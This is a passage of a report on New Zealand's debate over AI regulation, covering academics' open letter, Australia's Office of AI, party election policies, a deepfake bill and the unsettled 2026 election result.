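European testing might help the Wellington applicant if the company also sells the corrected version in New Zealand. It would be less useful to Māori applicants, because you can't learn much about how a tool treats Māori from data that represent job seekers in Hamburg.

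### The open letter

On 1 September 2025, Lensen, McGavin and Mudgway published an open letter to Prime Minister Christopher Luxon and opposition leader Chris Hipkins, as reported in IDM's *NZ Experts Demand Urgent AI Regulation*. They asked for "a bipartisan effort to produce risk management-based AI regulation" and a national AI oversight body. Writing to both leaders made sense because the law would have to survive a change of government, and an election was due the following year.

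More than 20 AI experts had signed the letter by the time Lensen discussed it on Morning Report the next day, according to RNZ's *Experts send open letter to govt calling for better AI regulation* (2025). By early November it had more than 500 signatures, including those of the Green Party's co-leaders, Chlöe Swarbrick and Marama Davidson. The count had passed 800 by February 2026, according to The Spinoff's *You can trace NZ's lack of AI regulation* (2026). The later totals measure public support rather than expert opinion, because anyone can sign through the online form, *Endorsement of NZ's AI Experts Call for Bipartisan AI Regulation*, which has no question about expertise.

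The signatories agreed that the government should do more, but favoured different laws. Lensen wanted something simpler than the EU's Act. He told Newstalk ZB in October that the Act had "its own issues or criticisms". By November he was suggesting that Parliament apply the risk principle by amending existing statutes, including the Official Information Act, the Bill of Rights Act, the Fair Trading Act and copyright law. McGavin would accept either a standalone AI Act or a revision of existing law.

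Alistair Knott, a professor of AI at Lensen's university, supported the oversight body but told the Science Media Centre that New Zealand does not need "a home-grown 'AI Act'" to govern how multinational companies develop AI. He thinks coalitions of countries should do that, and that New Zealand should concentrate on how people use AI at home. A national body would give the country a voice in talks between other countries' AI safety institutes and spot where AI changes the effect of a bill that seems to be about something else.

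Knott's example was the Fair Digital News Bargaining Bill, which would make search engines negotiate payment with New Zealand news providers. Google had begun to put AI summaries above its search results. These summaries used local journalism while giving readers less reason to visit the news sites. Knott said neither side of Parliament had properly recognised that the bill was now about AI.

Knott's proposed body would coordinate policy rather than enforce rules, so the government could create it without passing any new rules for business. In July Lensen had asked for "well-resourced enforcement mechanisms", which suggests inspectors and penalties. Michael Daubs, a media lecturer at the University of Otago and former government policy analyst, wanted binding law with redress for people harmed, and a central agency to oversee the work.

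Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, signed the letter but warned that companies may leave strict countries for permissive ones, as they do for lower taxes. Yuvaraj gave no example, and the risk depends on whom a law regulates. A developer that sells into Europe must comply with the EU's AI Act even if it moves offshore. A Wellington employer that needs staff in Wellington can't easily move its hiring abroad to avoid a disclosure duty. The more realistic danger for New Zealand is that a foreign developer decides the market is too small to justify separate compliance work. This is a reason to place duties on users, or to keep the rules close enough to another country's that a developer can comply with both at once.

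### Whether rules would raise trust and adoption

Lensen told the Science Media Centre that acting quickly to regulate AI would reduce harm, give businesses "regulatory confidence" and increase public trust. McGavin said that the lack of certainty had "likely stifled innovation more than promoted it". Reti also blamed uncertainty, but thought a promise not to add rules would resolve it.

In his July article, Lensen used two survey results to show that New Zealanders distrust AI. The first was that 66% were nervous about its impacts, a figure almost certainly from the 2024 round of the Ipsos online survey he had used in 2023. The share was 63% in 2023 and 65% in 2026, so it has barely changed.

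The second result, that New Zealand ranked third-to-last of 47 countries for trust, matches a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Its researchers surveyed more than 48,000 people between November 2024 and January 2025. People in emerging economies trusted AI more than people in rich ones did, which suggests that a country's rank depends on much besides its laws.

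Neither survey shows that regulation makes people trust AI. Both recorded opinions, and neither compared similar groups of people with and without AI regulation. New Zealand had no AI law in any of these years, so its figures cannot show what effect one would have. People who distrust AI may well want it regulated, but a law might not change their minds, especially if they never saw it enforced.

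The link from trust to adoption is even weaker. AI use among larger firms rose by 19 percentage points in a year with no new law. *Could NZ's next Christchurch Call be a push for fairer, safer AI?* (Lensen, Plaut and colleagues, 2026) cites InternetNZ figures showing that nearly eight in ten New Zealanders had used AI tools in the previous year, alongside growing unease. Low trust may still keep people from using AI for sensitive purposes such as medical diagnosis, but a count of people who have tried a chatbot would not show this.

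Of the firms in Datacom's survey that did not use AI, 43% gave a lack of expertise as their main reason. This is a problem for both sides' arguments, because small businesses would not learn how to use AI from a new law or from a promise to avoid one. Researchers could eventually test Lensen's claim better by comparing trust and adoption in the EU before and after the hiring rules start there in December 2027.

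## 2026: the call for an Office of AI and the election

In April 2026, Lensen and colleagues proposed in The Conversation that New Zealand lead an international push for responsible AI, as it had led the Christchurch Call. Lensen's earlier argument had focused on what Parliament should do at home.

The Call was a response to the attack of 15 March 2019, when a gunman killed 51 people at two Christchurch mosques and livestreamed the killings on Facebook. Two months later, New Zealand and France persuaded other governments and technology companies to sign voluntary commitments to curb terrorist and violent extremist content online.

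The four academics wanted New Zealand to join like-minded countries in pressing the big AI companies to watermark generated content, keep people in charge of their systems, audit for bias and report environmental impact. Local firms could then benefit from the country's reputation for trustworthy AI. Part of the academics' reasoning was that AI had helped to identify bombing targets in the US-Israeli war on Iran, and that the US Department of War had pressed AI companies to allow wide military use of their systems. They wrote that New Zealanders have little say in how these products develop or whom they serve.

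The Christchurch Call shows that a small country can get companies to negotiate, but it is a poor guide to what they would agree to on AI. Few companies wanted to defend hosting footage of a massacre, whereas a bias audit costs money and may reveal something embarrassing. New Zealand would also be asking companies to accept duties that it doesn't impose on them at home.

The article cites a survey in which two-thirds of respondents said they would stop using a company's products if its use of AI concerned them. Many of them probably would not, but some people do act on such concerns. Users reportedly deleted ChatGPT at three times the usual rate after OpenAI agreed to broad "lawful" military uses.

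### The Southland data centre

In July, Lensen asked in Science Media Centre's *Should NZ copy Australia's 'Office of AI'?* why the country was allowing a $3.5 billion data centre that "will drive up power prices, use drinking water, and export profits overseas" in return for a few local jobs. The data centre had won approval at Makarewa, which 1News' *Labour pledges AI office, data centre rules, automated decision curbs* (2026) places ten minutes north of Invercargill.

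Lensen gave no figures. In Ireland, data centres used 23% of all metered electricity in 2025 and pushed up household costs, according to The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where's all the AI policy?* (2026). At an investment summit in July, industry leaders responded that newer closed-loop cooling uses far less water, and that long-term contracts with data centres help generators pay for new wind and solar farms. Both sides could be right, depending on how a company builds and powers its centre. But New Zealand had no specific rule requiring closed-loop cooling or protecting households from higher power prices, which supports Lensen's case for regulation better than his forecast does.

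He also complained that no major party had released a standalone AI policy for the November election. That was true in July, but Labour published its policy in September and the Greens published theirs in October.

### An office before the rules

In August, Lensen commented on the Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese's announcement of an Office of AI, a central government unit to coordinate AI policy. He told The Spinoff that a New Zealand equivalent was an "obvious" move and "an easy win that doesn't cost a lot". The New Zealand government could set up the office first and use it to work out what rules the country needs. Gehan Gunasekara, a privacy law specialist at the University of Auckland, cited as a precedent the office of the Privacy Commissioner, which New Zealand created in 1991, two years before the privacy rules came into force.

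Knott thought the government already had most of what an office would need. He told the Science Media Centre that the government was centralising its digital services in one agency and setting up a national centre of AI expertise, and could build an office on both. This makes Lensen's claim about cost plausible, though neither of them gave a figure. Knott declared that he belonged to a group applying to a government AI research fund.

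An office of this kind, like the body Knott proposed in 2025, would lack the enforcement powers that Lensen had asked for. In September he described to Tribe a stronger body, an AI institute with a mandate to "oversee and govern" the use of AI in New Zealand.

In August Lensen also made a new argument, that New Zealand's trading partners "all have some version of AI regulations" and that without its own the country looks "like someone you don't want to trade with". The claim about partners holds only if "some version" is read loosely, since the United States has no general federal AI law and Canada's bill lapsed. The EU's AI Act also binds foreign sellers, so European buyers don't depend on New Zealand law for protection. Lensen may be right about how other governments see New Zealand, but for now this is a guess, since he gave no example of a lost deal or a complaint from a partner.

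### How far ahead Australia is

Australia has no AI Act either. In 2024 its government planned mandatory requirements, known as guardrails, for high-risk uses of AI, but it later abandoned them, as Lisa Given, an information scientist at RMIT University, told the Science Media Centre. In the 2025 comments to the Science Media Centre, McGavin had called both the guardrails and the EU's Act "highly instructive" for New Zealand. Lensen had called Australia's work a good starting point. Australia had therefore already dropped the part of its policy closest to risk-based regulation when Lensen held the country up as an example in 2026.

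The Office of AI, in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, is to develop a single national framework that brings together work on energy, education, jobs, copyright and defence. Albanese also promised clear rules on where companies can build large data centres and how much power and water they can use. According to Given, this was a shift towards a "more hands-on and proactive" government. Raffaele Ciriello, of the University of Sydney, called the announcement "too little, too late" and thought the government still cared mainly about attracting investment.

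Australia is more clearly ahead in narrower laws. MacManus (2026), in *New Zealand is falling behind on tech regulations*, compared the two countries problem by problem:

| Problem | Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Online abuse | An eSafety Commissioner since 2015, who can order platforms to remove content | Complaints to Netsafe or the District Court, case by case |
| Scams | Duties on banks, telecoms companies and platforms, with fines of up to A$50 million per breach from March 2027 | A voluntary industry code |
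| Sexual deepfakes | A crime since 2024, with up to seven years in prison | A bill, with up to three years in prison |
| Under-16s on social media | A minimum-age law since December 2025 | A bill that two of the three governing parties stopped supporting |

Some of these laws are less effective in practice than they appear. A study by Australia's internet regulator found that more than 80% of underage teenagers were still getting onto the platforms. But New Zealand's gap is partly a choice. In 2023 officials drew up plans for a regulator that could fine platforms, and the minister Brooke van Velden later scrapped the plans.

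New Zealand therefore lags Australia in enforceable protections against particular harms and in having a regulator to apply them, but not in general AI legislation. This supports Lensen's complaint about the pace. It also partly supports Collins's 2024 argument that a government can deal with AI through ordinary statutes, because that is largely how Australia got ahead, though her approach depends on updating those statutes.

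### The small-market objection

Tom Barraclough, who directs the Brainbox Institute, set out the practical case against a New Zealand AI Act in slides from about March 2024. The slides predate Lensen's 2026 comments and were not a reply to him. Barraclough expected that making such a law would be complex, and that it would have limited influence, be difficult to enforce and carry a "real risk of market exit".

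New Zealand has just over five million people, so a foreign developer may withdraw a product rather than pay to comply. If the developer stays online and ignores the law, a regulator would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or assets in the country. Barraclough also expected New Zealand to benefit from "overflow effects" when larger places regulate. He predicted that any local legislation would be targeted, and gave crimes using synthetic media as an example.

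Lensen told The Spinoff in August that by aligning with a partner such as Australia or the EU, New Zealand could "copy their homework", and big technology companies would find it easier to comply. A company that had already done the testing and paperwork for Europe would have little to gain by leaving New Zealand.

That answers the objection about market exit well, but the one about enforcement less well, because a familiar rule is no easier to enforce against a company with no presence in New Zealand. The objection about influence largely stands, since New Zealand would be adopting choices that other countries had made.

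New Zealand also has fewer finished rules to copy than Lensen implied. The EU's duties for hiring tools don't start until December 2027, and Australia dropped its guardrails. New Zealand could copy the EU's disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes now, or Australia's law on scams. Lensen also said the country has its own considerations, including data sovereignty, Te Tiriti and a population that biased systems might treat differently. Each rule added for local reasons would reduce the saving for foreign companies, though by much less if the extra duties fell on New Zealand hospitals and employers.

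Barraclough has since written more favourably about regulation. *Sovereign AI* (Barraclough, 2026) lists it among five things that would help New Zealand gain more control over AI, because it can "provide certainty and stability" and build public acceptance. The slides don't call for an AI Act, but they are close to Lensen's view that rules can help adoption.

### A global slowdown

In September, after a series of AI hacking incidents, the heads of AI companies called for international cooperation to slow the technology's development. Lensen told Tribe that he would "love to see" a global agreement but found it hard to imagine in the current geopolitical climate.

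Lensen compared efforts to regulate AI with environmental treaties. He said the Montreal Protocol succeeded in protecting the ozone layer because there was a clear alternative to the harmful chemicals and the cost of acting was much lower, whereas the Paris Agreement's aim of limiting warming to 1.5°C had failed. He thought that the international AI summits, like the climate conferences, had not produced the systemic change people deserve.

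Mudgway also expected a slowdown agreement to be difficult, but noted that countries had limited nuclear technology in similarly tense times. She was more worried that the discussion would focus too much on the most advanced models. Sexualised deepfakes "do not depend on AI reaching some future level of capability", she said (Mitchell, 2026, *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow*).

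Lensen instead proposed that New Zealand "band together with other middle powers", an idea he took from Canadian prime minister Mark Carney's speech at Davos. This would do more than copying to address New Zealand's limited influence, because a group of countries has many more customers than New Zealand alone. Middle powers could set conditions for selling AI in their markets, which might change how companies design their products. But they could not make the leading AI companies slow down, because those companies are in the United States and China.

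### What the parties offered

Labour launched its policy on 9 September. Its *AI in New Zealand's Interests Action Plan* (2026) promised an Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and a senior minister responsible for AI. The office would coordinate policy, develop standards for responsible use and set expectations for what agencies buy. Labour said the office would come from existing resources, but its technology spokesperson, Reuben Davidson, could not say how much the wider plan would cost, according to an RNZ story republished as IT Brief's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026). Party leader Chris Hipkins made no apology for the similarities with Australia, and said that aligning with it would give businesses in both countries more certainty.

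Labour also promised an online safety regulator, a ban on non-consensual deepfake pornography, and work with tribes on how agencies collect and govern Māori data. It promised "proportionate" regulation, but not an AI Act or risk tiers.

In 2023, Lensen had asked whether the government should automate decisions on benefits. On this subject, Labour wrote that National had changed the law to allow automated decisions in the Ministry of Social Development, which pays benefits. Labour would keep a person accountable for any government decision that affects someone's access to a service.

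The Greens went further, according to News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026). Their AI office would grow into an independent commission. They would rule out fully automated public-service decisions that could substantively affect someone's life, and give people a right to challenge AI-assisted decisions. They also wanted audits of high-risk algorithms, which come closer to Lensen's risk-based regulation than any other party proposal.

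National kept to its 2025 strategy. According to News Wire, its technology spokesperson, Penny Simmonds, told RNZ that the party wanted to be "fast followers of good practice" and did not want a separate AI office or safety agency. She warned against regulating "hypothetical scenarios", much as Collins had warned against rules for speculated harms. Like Labour and the Greens, National wanted new AI data centres to bring their own power supply.

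Following other countries and copying their homework are similar policies, since both let other countries write the rules first. The disagreement is about how soon New Zealand should act on those rules. It has not been fast on sexual deepfakes, since Australia made sharing them a crime in 2024.

ACT, a free-market party in the governing coalition, saw little need for Labour's plan. Its leader, David Seymour, who was minister for regulation, told RNZ that his ministry had already issued guidance on using AI safely. He also said the country had an online safety regulator in the Department of Internal Affairs, "called NetSafe." But the ministry's guidance is voluntary, and Netsafe is not part of the department and cannot fine anyone.

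### The deepfake bill

The most concrete AI proposal before Parliament came from one of Seymour's own MPs. Laura McClure's Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill is a member's bill, meaning that an MP who is not a minister put it forward. It would expand the legal definition of an "intimate visual recording" to include images created, synthesised or altered to show a person's likeness without consent (New Zealand Parliament, 2026). The bill is meant to close the gap in the criminal law that Mudgway had identified.

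McClure at first told RNZ (2025) that the deepfake bill was "a simple tweak to existing laws" that would not create a new regulatory regime. By July 2026, she was telling a select committee that it was a "first step" and that MPs should consider wider changes, possibly including regulation of AI, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Deepfake bill 'first step' in AI regulation* (2026). She said police found it hard to prosecute under the existing law because they had to prove intent to cause harm.

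In August, Lensen cited the bill to illustrate the kind of harm that New Zealand's rules should address. The Privacy Commissioner supported it as "a small but useful step" but identified a gap in it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *OPC Submission on Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* (2026) explains that existing offences also cover recordings of intimate areas of a person's body, but the bill would not extend that part of the law to synthetic images.

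### The position in early December

The election on 7 November did not settle who would govern. In the final count of 27 November, National won 40 seats, ACT 13 and New Zealand First 12. That gave the governing coalition 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority (MacManus, 2026, *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*). Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori won 58 between them. The centrist Opportunity Party won the other seven, enough to keep the coalition in power but not to give the left a majority.

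Luxon, now caretaker prime minister, met Opportunity's leader, Qiulae Wong, on 29 November. The talks looked difficult. New Zealand First had ruled out working with Opportunity, and Wong did not want New Zealand First's leader, Winston Peters, as foreign minister. She also insisted that the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears claims that the Crown has breached Te Tiriti, be left alone, while ACT had campaigned to abolish it. Chapman (2026), in *Untangling the spider's web of coalition negotiations*, reported that Seymour wanted a government by Christmas, but Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, thought a government was unlikely before the new year.

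Opportunity's position on AI is unclear, and neither of those bottom lines concerns AI. An Office of AI therefore looked unlikely under a National-led government unless a coalition partner asked for one. The opposition could not easily force the government to create one, because the government of the day decides whether to set up a unit inside the prime minister's department.

The deepfake bill had better prospects, since every party then in Parliament had voted for it at its first reading on 20 May. But it had passed no other vote, and the committee's report was due on 19 November, after the election. Unfinished bills lapse when Parliament dissolves, so the new Parliament would have to reinstate the bill before it could proceed.
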